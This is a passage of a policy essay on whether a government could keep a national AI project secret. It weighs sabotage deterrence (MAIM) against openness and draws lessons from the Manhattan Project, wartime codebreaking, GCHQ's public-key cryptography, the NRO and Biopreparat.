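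It is less clear that better AI deters rivals. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, and varied what they knew about a rival's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy. AI could do much less then, and I expect players would pay more attention today. Still, until someone repeats the games, planners have little evidence that revealing a powerful model would make a rival back down.

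### The threat of sabotage

Rivals might also attack an AI project before it is finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they would, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The argument begins with the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear weapons. Rivals could not rely on promises that this would not happen, so each would spy on the others' projects and disable any that seemed close to success. The clearest trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The attacks would start small, with hackers secretly spoiling training runs or making chips fail, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centers. A state that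 expected such attacks would hesitate to try for dominance.

Someone running a national project could conclude from this that it should hide its capabilities, because rivals might attack what they can see. But they could also conclude that it should reveal them, because rivals who suspect a hidden project may assume the worst and attack on weaker evidence.

Whether a government is safer hiding a project or revealing it depends on how likely a rival is to discover it. If an attack does the same damage either way, hiding is safer only when the chance that a rival discovers the project, multiplied by the chance that it then attacks, is lower than the chance that it would attack an open project. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of attacking a hidden project it discovers and a 10% chance of attacking an open one. Hiding is then safer only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. A small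 team might keep the chance that low for a while, but a project with several enormous data centers probably could not do so over several years.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would invite panic. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, let each other verify what they are doing, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like an escalation.

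But each state would still be tempted to cheat. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the prospect of sabotage gives both sides strong incentives for extreme secrecy, and even for spreading false information that understates their progress. He also doubts that spies could judge a project correctly. They can see chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers. A state might also be attacked for stockpiling chips that it wanted only for an ordinary cloud computing program.

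The sabotage standoff also requires projects to be secure enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes. A national project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants, built to keep out Chinese intelligence, would not meet the second condition if it worked as planned.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a circular argument in the case for openness. States accept inspections because of the threat of sabotage, but a state can't make a precise threat until inspections show it what its rival is doing. The essay also argues that sabotage would mostly cause delays, since developers can return to a saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges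 it could have reached.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt one country could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also cite Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, who object that a state gains nothing by stopping when threatened, because it loses its program either way. If so, a determined government would continue its program and hide as much as it could.

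Hendrycks and Khoja answer that once AI took over research, it would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react, and that deterrence often works without exact limits. For example, American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested how severe it would have to be. They also say that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whatever theory the two sides followed. This is fair, but it doesn't give either government a reason to reveal its capabilities first.

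I think the sabotage argument favors openness for the world but secrecy for each project, at least until a rival becomes suspicious. Limited openness then becomes safer for the project too. The question is unsettled in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and would accept a faster race if it were more transparent. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. Karl Mueller lists both concealing facilities and reassuring rivals as ways to prevent an attack, but a government would find it hard to do both at the same site.

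Other RAND proposals would reduce the pressure to choose. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against whatever its rivals build. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack a project it could not see into.

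### When governments prefer silence

Surprise is the oldest reason for secrecy. Militaries value technological surprise because an enemy who doesn't know about a weapon can't prepare for it, though Mahnken notes that such surprise has rarely if ever decided a war. They sometimes leave a weapon unused to keep it secret. In 1986 the Air Force nearly sent the F-117 to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that the aircraft existed.

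Spying usually requires even more secrecy. If an agency uses AI to break into a rival's networks, it may lose its access as soon as the rival finds out. It also gains nothing by revealing the capability, since its purpose is to observe the rival's behavior without changing it. The intercepts from 1983 were an exception because the United States could easily replace what it gave up.

Governments may also stay silent to avoid provoking a race. Chessen and Martell fear that a militarized American program would start one with China, which builds power plants and other large infrastructure much faster than the United States does. Secrecy might postpone the race, though a secret program that was discovered would look more threatening than an open one.

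During the Cold War, American strategists were often happy to provoke Soviet spending. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military raised its air defense budget by 8% a year, and money it spent on radar could not be spent on attacking NATO. Mahnken suggests that revealing progress in autonomy, among other fields, could make today's rivals waste money too. I think this would backfire with general AI, because a rival that responds by spending more on AI gets better AI, which it can use for almost anything.

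A government may also plan to reveal a secret capability. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, lists three reasons states might do so during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a standoff, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A secret AI system could therefore stay hidden through years of peace and then suddenly become public in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

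### How the balance tips for each secret

Governments have more reason to reveal the existence of a large project than to hide it. Officials can hardly defend its budget in public or claim credit for it while it is secret, and knowing only that it exists doesn't help a rival much. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small classified branch of a company, which may never need defending in public. An agency that uses AI mainly for spying would also prefer to say nothing.

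At first, a government has reason to hide that a capability is possible, because it cannot take that knowledge back after revealing it. Once a rival seems likely to develop the capability anyway, the government has less reason to keep it secret, and officials will want credit for being first.

Whether a government would reveal its level of capability is the hardest question to judge. Deterrence and prestige both require showing something, but if the government showed everything, a rival would learn exactly how far behind it is. Officials would probably release a few impressive results and hide their best system, so outsiders should treat an announcement they can check as the minimum the project can do, and one they can't check as a possible bluff.

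Governments have little reason to reveal their methods, because they can deter enemies, reassure allies and win votes without explaining how they trained a model. The main exception would be an agreement with rivals to inspect each other's projects. Inspectors would need to see enough of the work to tell whether AI systems were running the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI verifiers that could check this without exposing code or classified material, but describes them as speculative.

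## Compare with the Manhattan Project

Soviet intelligence knew about the Manhattan Project, the usual example given by people who think a government could hide a huge technical effort. The US Army took over the American atomic program in 1942 and eventually spent about $2 billion on it. Some 130,000 people helped build the bomb, according to The Atlantic's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, and most of them did not know what they were building. Soviet intelligence had known about the Allied work for about four years when the wartime director of censorship called it the "best-kept single secret of the war".

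### The physicists' own silence

Scientists tried to keep fission research secret before the government did. In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium atom can split, or fission, when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, feared that each split might release more neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He and a few friends asked laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to share results on this question privately and delay publishing them.

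Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts how close physicists came to agreeing not to publish their uranium research. The Americans and British mostly agreed, some reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. The group doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, and expected the Germans to find out anyway. They also worried about raising money for nuclear power if someone else published first. Though they had no customers, they felt much the same pressure as a company that has to impress investors. After their paper appeared in April 1939, British and German physicists alerted their governments to the possibilities of uranium.

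A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in June 1940, while France was falling to Germany. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them, and within weeks American journals had stopped publishing sensitive fission research. No official ordered this, because the government's uranium committee had left censorship to the physicists.

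Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had by then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that it could be used in a nuclear reactor. They kept the figure secret. German scientists measured it later that year and got it wrong. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany never committed the money and people that a bomb required, so it probably would not have built one even with the correct figure.

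The physicists also missed a paper published on June 15, in which two Berkeley scientists reported the first step on the route to plutonium, the material in the Nagasaki bomb. The two published it because they had not noticed that their work was relevant to fission weapons. People who don't know what is sensitive can reveal it by accident, and the Army's later rules kept most of its workers from knowing.

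### Sites, compartments and the press

The project had three main sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs; Hanford, Washington, made plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The need for secrecy required remote locations and led the Army to use subterfuge when it hired workers and bought supplies, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Neighbors knew about the sites, and about 1,200 of them had to move to make room for Hanford, but fences and distance hid what the sites were for.

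General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered compartmentalization the heart of security. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how extensively he applied it. Rules against sharing information between divisions led Henry Smyth, a physicist who headed two of them, to joke that he was forbidden to talk to himself. The Army divided up the blueprints of its plants so that nobody could learn much from one set. It told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant were given a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

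Many scientists hated compartmentalization. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of it, and Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Groves believed it kept people focused on their own jobs and made the project faster. Szilard's figure is impossible to check, and he had been objecting to the rules for years. If he was even half right, an AI project run this way could lose its lead, since its competitors may be only a few months behind.

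The government relied on a voluntary code for newspapers, and editors who broke it risked only a rebuke. On June 28, 1943, Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had been reluctant to agree, presumably because anyone who received the list could learn from it which words mattered. The project's security staff eventually checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines.

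The censors let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news, because complete silence about thousands of new arrivals would have looked stranger. At Hanford, Colonel Franklin Matthias promised local editors the story as soon as it broke. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as saying he kept the promise on the day of the first bombing.

### Getting the money past Congress

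Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, warned President Roosevelt that defending the project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay by the historian Alex Wellerstein for the Federation of American Scientists. Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds, and the Army then used money that Congress had granted to its Corps of Engineers. Bush had guessed that an expanded program would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final bill, but hardly anyone outside the project could complain about the overrun.

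By early 1944 the project expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, which was too much to take quietly from engineering funds. On February 18, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall told three leaders of the House of Representatives what the money was for. Stimson and Bush told four senators in June, and all seven lawmakers promised to help. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson went through the floor debates and found nobody who questioned the item. One of the briefed members apparently told a reporter, but Speaker Sam Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism, and the story never ran.

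This arrangement was under strain within a year. In February 1945 Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, warned him of "growing restlessness and impatience" among members of Congress (Patterson, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). Members had been hearing about the project from their constituents, which was hard to prevent with 120,000 people working at its sites, and there were rumors of waste and expensive housing. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had already cost $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions.

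Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who regularly inspected military sites for waste, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. He suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads and housing. That May, Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back ready to support the budget.

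Engel became suspicious without knowing any physics, because he noticed that the Army was spending a lot of money on places he was not allowed to visit. When Harry Truman was a senator, he wanted his committee on military waste to visit Hanford, and the War Department turned him away too. Today's classified budgets, which may have grown out of the 1944 arrangement, give officials a more regular way to deal with legislators like them.

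### What leaked, and what counted as a leak

Every Manhattan Project worker had to sign a pledge of silence, yet security agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached an unauthorized person. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports this figure from the project's official history. The agents also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage, but never traced any sabotage to an enemy agent.

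The history counted "loose talk" as a leak, so most of the 1,500 cases were indiscretions by people who meant no harm, and few resembled a modern leak to the press. Offenders usually got a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. Agents followed up even trivial cases. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached that the power of God was infinitely greater than the energy in uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

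Some press leaks were more serious. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and several Tennessee newspapers quoted a general who said the Clinton Engineer Works, the Army's name for Oak Ridge, was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

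The worst leak came on March 13, 1944, when the Cleveland Press published an article by John Raper, a columnist who had been on vacation in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it in full. Raper named Los Alamos, estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and reported that armed guards escorted visitors in and out. He identified the scientist in charge as J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physics professor. He had also heard that no mechanic could finish a piece of work before passing it to someone else, and that people nearby had heard tremendous explosions.

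Raper did not know what Oppenheimer was building. He reported local guesses that it was chemical weapons, ordnance or a ray that would stop the engines of German planes. A foreign intelligence officer who knew some physics could have made a better guess. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The Office of Censorship stopped Time magazine from following up on his story. Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have acted on it.

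The official totals are a poor measure of how well the secret held, because agents could count only what they had noticed. They had broken up Soviet spying at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and according to the part of the history written in 1944, nobody had passed on a substantial amount of information. Aftergood points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) that this was wrong. Agents found out about the spying at Los Alamos only after the war, and in 2019 historians confirmed that there had been a fourth spy there.

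### How the Soviet Union learned

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet armed forces, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet program, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The articles were missing because the physicists had censored themselves, which kept the carbon figure from Germany but also alerted Flerov to the secret research.

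People tend to make too much of the story of Flerov's letter. *Georgy Flerov*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Stalin's intelligence services were also ahead of Flerov. Britain decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets within days, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says the secret reports of 1941 suggested otherwise and led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear scientists.

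Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed and that other physicists thought a bomb was feasible. Even that took expertise, and he knew which authors and topics to look for because he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. But he could not learn how far the Americans had got or which methods worked. The sketch of a bomb that he sent to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, was his own idea.

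Spies supplied the rest. In October 1944 Merkulov, one of the heads of Soviet intelligence, promised more detailed information on uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). Los Alamos had been open for about a year and a half when, that same month, a teenage physicist there named Theodore Hall went to the Communist Party's office in New York and offered to help. He soon handed over a report on the laboratory's scientists and on the basic science of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a chain reaction.

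Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, worked on implosion. According to the laboratory history *Spies*, he gave his courier sketches of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, provided a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism. The fourth known spy at Los Alamos was Oscar Seborer, an Army technician. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee 2021), by two of the laboratory's historians, finds that laboratory documents suggest Seborer was not the most damaging of the four, although some people have called him that.

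Spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two spies separately supplied the implosion design. This mattered because Soviet officials feared that the FBI had planted false information, and the scientists had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed.

The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was a copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which would mean spying saved them two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, suspects that it may have saved less time, since Soviet scientists laboriously rechecked everything they received. Two years would be a very large gain in AI, where DeepSeek needed about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

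### Who found out what

The table sorts the results by audience. For an atomic project, "level" means how close it was to a working bomb.

| Audience | Existence | Feasibility | Level | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Mostly held, despite suspicions | Held | Held | Held |
| Japan | Held until Hiroshima | Held until Hiroshima | Held until Hiroshima | Held |
| Soviet Union | Lost from the start | Lost in 1941 | Largely lost by 1945 | Lost in 1944–45 |
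| Congress | Lost in part through rumors | Held, except from a few leaders | Held, except from a few leaders | Held |
| American public | Lost in part near the sites | Held until Hiroshima | Held until Hiroshima | Held until the official report |

The German and Japanese rows are weak evidence that the secrecy worked, because hardly anyone tested it. The Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, reported in early 1944 that it had found no Axis espionage, only "suspicious indications". Wellerstein argues that this was largely because German and Japanese intelligence in the United States barely functioned. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb hit a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford, but nobody in Japan seems to have known what it had done. Germany may have suspected something. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports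 that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, later said that worry about an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's attitude to the field.

Groves kept his secret best from people over whom the government had some authority, which may reflect his priorities. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites Wellerstein's view that project security had three aims: to stop Axis spying, to stop Allied spying, and to keep scientists, politicians and the public from seeing the whole picture. Only the effort to stop Allied spying failed. Groves worried a great deal about Congress cutting off his money or investigating him after the war. He later told a congressional hearing that his security staff had concentrated more on preventing indiscretions than on finding disloyal employees.

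The Soviet row is therefore the most relevant to a hidden AI project. China has capable intelligence services and its own AI researchers, and it knows what to look for.

### Why the government published so much in August 1945

On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was developed. It seems odd that General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, approved it.

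Officials published the Smyth Report partly because they believed that citizens should know about something as important as atomic weapons. They also thought that the Soviets could easily find out most of what was in it. Now that everybody knew the bomb existed, reporters would be questioning tens of thousands of former workers, who had no clear idea of what they could say. With a single official account, they could use it to tell what they were allowed to discuss. Groves also feared that uncontrolled disclosures would "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

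Smyth left out many technical details, which Groves considered the real secrets. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time, and Gordin judges them "more right than wrong". The Soviets used the report as a guide to separating uranium, as a checklist of problems to solve, and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into their program. They filled some of the gaps with material from their spies.

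A government running an AI project could face the same choice as soon as it used its system openly. The public would learn at once that the system existed and that such a system could be built, and the government would find it hard to avoid explaining some of the rest. Officials who had planned to protect only the most technical details might then reveal more than they intended.

### What was easier then, and what was harder

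The war made it much easier to ask people to keep quiet. The project's historians thought that workers kept its secrets mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, rather than fear of punishment. The war also gave the Army unusual power over people it distrusted. When agents caught employees of the Berkeley laboratory passing information to the Soviets, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them. An American government could hardly draft an AI researcher for that purpose in peacetime.

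A government-run AI project could not count on the press either. The wartime censorship code worked because most editors supported the war and wanted to comply. Edmondson doubts that even then a reporter would have rushed out a single-source story after the Speaker had objected, so the Rayburn anecdote is weaker evidence about the wartime press than it seems. But someone doing Byron Price's job today would also have to persuade foreign websites and anyone with a social media account.

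There was also no atomic industry in 1942, and few people outside physics could have recognized a bomb factory. A government-run AI project would work in a field where companies launch products every month and thousands of outsiders know what a large training run requires. But the industry would also give the project some cover, because a few more data centers or unpublished methods would attract less attention than the sudden absence of fission papers that Flerov noticed.

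In other ways Groves had the harder job. Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80% of the money, and Los Alamos only 4%, because making the uranium and plutonium required factories on a scale nobody had tried before. Groves also had to accept scientists from Britain, including Fuchs. Groves was short of qualified people and in a hurry, so he cleared Oppenheimer in July 1943, weeks after a security officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Many educated people in the West sympathized with the Soviet Union, which gave Soviet intelligence a large pool of possible spies. China has no comparable following among American researchers, though some may feel loyal to it or believe on principle that software should be open.

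The biggest difference is how much work a rival would still have to do after a theft. The Soviets had the implosion design by 1945, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, and they didn't test a bomb until 1949. A rival that stole an AI model's weights would need only the chips to run the model. Stopping spies would therefore matter even more to an AI project than it did to the Manhattan Project.

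### Whether to keep the comparison

American officials often make the comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes proposals to bring public and private talent together around AI infrastructure, as the Army did for the atomic bomb.

Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: who controls the technology, what safety means for each, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself. A bomb kills directly, on one leader's order, while a released AI model does its damage later, when people misuse it. Governments have also never released a nuclear weapon for the public to use and improve. Gibbons wants the American government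 to have more time to deal with the dangers, which is the opposite of what people usually mean when they call for a new Manhattan Project. She does find the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person enormous power, whether a president or the head of an AI company.

The historian Adam Tooze thinks that analogies like the Manhattan Project mislead because they comfort people, since the nuclear arms race, for example, ended without a nuclear war (Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*). An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, argues that it is dangerous to treat artificial general intelligence as a "wonder weapon" when it will be more like a general-purpose technology. As early as 2013, Wellerstein objected to calls for new Manhattan Projects of any kind. He pointed out that secrecy had hidden the original project's rising costs and its drift from deterring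 Germany to bombing Japan.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI should have a Manhattan Project, or that it will change war as the bomb did. They matter less to whether a government can hide a large technical program, which depends on money, buildings, staff and spies. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that AI is more like nuclear weapons than like electricity or the internet, because so much of the difficulty lies in one step that a state could try to guard, which for AI is training the model.

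Belief in the comparison may also make it more accurate. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that governments might deliberately imitate the Manhattan Project. An American AI project with remote sites, strict compartments and only a few informed legislators would probably share some of its weaknesses, including the risk that an uninformed legislator would question the spending, as Representative Albert Engel did.

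## Compare with other secret government programs

Unlike the Manhattan Project's factories, much of what an AI project would want to hide is knowledge, such as a training method one researcher could explain to another in an afternoon. Government cryptographers have kept similar secrets, and enough of their work is now public to show how long those secrets lasted.

### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The recipient publishes one number that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second number private to decrypt it.

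James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on the problem of managing the huge quantities of keys the armed forces needed. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought secure communication obviously required a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. Then he read a 1944 report in which an unknown author at Bell Telephone proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterward, so that an eavesdropper would hear nothing useful. The scheme was impractical, but it showed that a recipient could help hide the message. Ellis wondered one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that it could.

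Ellis's proof, written up inside GCHQ in 1970, uses three enormous lookup tables that anyone may see. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*. The sender looks up *x* and the message *p* together in the second table and sends back the result, *z*. The recipient then looks up *z* and *k* in the third table, which gives *p*. An eavesdropper sees *x* and *z* but cannot work backward to *k* if the tables are large and random enough. Nobody could build tables that big, so Ellis had shown that this kind of encryption was possible but had no practical way to do it.

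His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. An eavesdropper would need the two primes to recover the message, and finding them from *N* is extremely slow. Soon afterward Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Each raises a known number to a secret power and sends the other the result. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, which gives both the same number to use as the key.

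Outsiders caught up quickly. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976 and Williamson's method that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method in April 1977. GCHQ gave its own account publicly only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998). *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reported that Diffie accepted the agency's claim to parallel invention.

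GCHQ therefore hid its achievement for 27 years, but it had the idea to itself for only six of them and a workable version for about three. Those three years would matter more to a rival than the full 27.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker uses a cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Some input differences make certain output differences more likely than chance, and the attacker uses these patterns to gradually work out the key.

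An IBM team knew about the technique by 1974, when it was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that IBM withheld the reasons for the design after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA). Publishing them would have revealed the technique, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

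The advantage lasted about 16 years. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against another cipher in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir then applied it to a range of ciphers, including DES and FEAL, which its Japanese designers had described as better than DES in several respects. An agency that knew the technique in the 1980s could presumably have read messages that FEAL's users thought were safe.

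Because the reasons were kept secret, many people suspected that DES contained a hidden trapdoor, and Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to show that it didn't. Others worked out several of the design rules by studying the published cipher. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that almost any change to the cipher's structure made it much weaker, which strongly suggested that its designers had known what they were defending against. A government that released a version of a secret AI model might similarly reveal some of its methods.

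Outsiders took 16 years to find differential cryptanalysis but three to find a workable public-key system. Luck must explain some of the difference, since these are only two cases. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, but thousands now work on AI at competing companies, so three years is probably a better guide for AI than 16.

### Reading German messages without showing it

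Britain's wartime codebreakers had a harder task, because they had to keep a secret while their own side used it. At Bletchley Park, they read German military messages encrypted on Enigma machines. Germany could have ended this by changing its machines or procedures, so British commanders needed another explanation for each success. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent an aircraft over it so the crews would think it had spotted them. Early in the war, intelligence officers attributed decrypted messages to an invented spy called Boniface. Later, special units carried the material to a few senior commanders and made sure those commanders kept no copies.

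Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, suspected that their cipher had been broken and ordered several investigations. His experts decided that the cipher was sound and blamed radar, direction finding or spies. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the submarines' machines, and Bletchley could not read their messages for about ten months. The codebreakers lost their access even though the Germans had not discovered the secret.

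About 9,000 people worked for Bletchley at its peak, and the British public learned little about what they had done until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. The Soviet Union had found out three decades earlier from its spy John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and gave his handlers decrypted German messages. As with the atomic bomb, an ally's spy learned the secret but the enemy did not.

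From early 1944, Bletchley also had Colossus, an electronic computer that helped break another German cipher. Colossus was kept secret and left out of histories of computing until the 1970s, but the secrecy did not hold the technology back for long, because American engineers were already building ENIAC, which the US Army showed to the press in February 1946.

### An agency that officially did not exist

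The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, was officially secret for 31 years, but the government hid much less than that suggests. *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008) recounts that the satellite effort began in the open. *Aviation Week* reported on a reorganization of the Air Force program in August 1960, and the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory listed the program's director in April 1961.

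The Defense Department created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in September 1961 and stopped discussing satellites publicly. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane the year before, and President Kennedy's advisers worried that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites that the United States openly acknowledged. The secrecy was partly meant to avoid embarrassing the Soviets, who could track satellites by radar anyway.

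The New York Times mentioned the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in January 1971, so briefly that no other paper followed up. In 1973 a congressional report named it by mistake, and the Washington Post published a long article about it that December. For several years afterward, Pentagon press officers confirmed that the NRO existed when reporters asked. In 1980 a consultant sent the NRO a paper on declassifying its name. A senior NRO official apparently circled the sentence that mentioned these confirmations, and the press office stopped giving them.

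In a 1991 article, Stansfield Turner, a former director of central intelligence, still had to call the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency." The Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) acknowledged the NRO that September, but the government kept the agency's structure and its signals intelligence satellites secret. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA in the early 1970s, had feared that one harmless disclosure would lead to damaging ones, but the government released the NRO's name and kept most of the rest secret.

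A government can keep denying a program long after anyone interested has learned of it. Officials' refusal to confirm an AI project is therefore very weak evidence about whether one exists or who knows about it.

### Biopreparat

In 1971, shortly before the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, its leaders secretly ordered a new program to develop them with genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* puts Biopreparat's staff at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. The figure comes from Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who describes a network of more than forty sites in his memoir, *Biohazard*.

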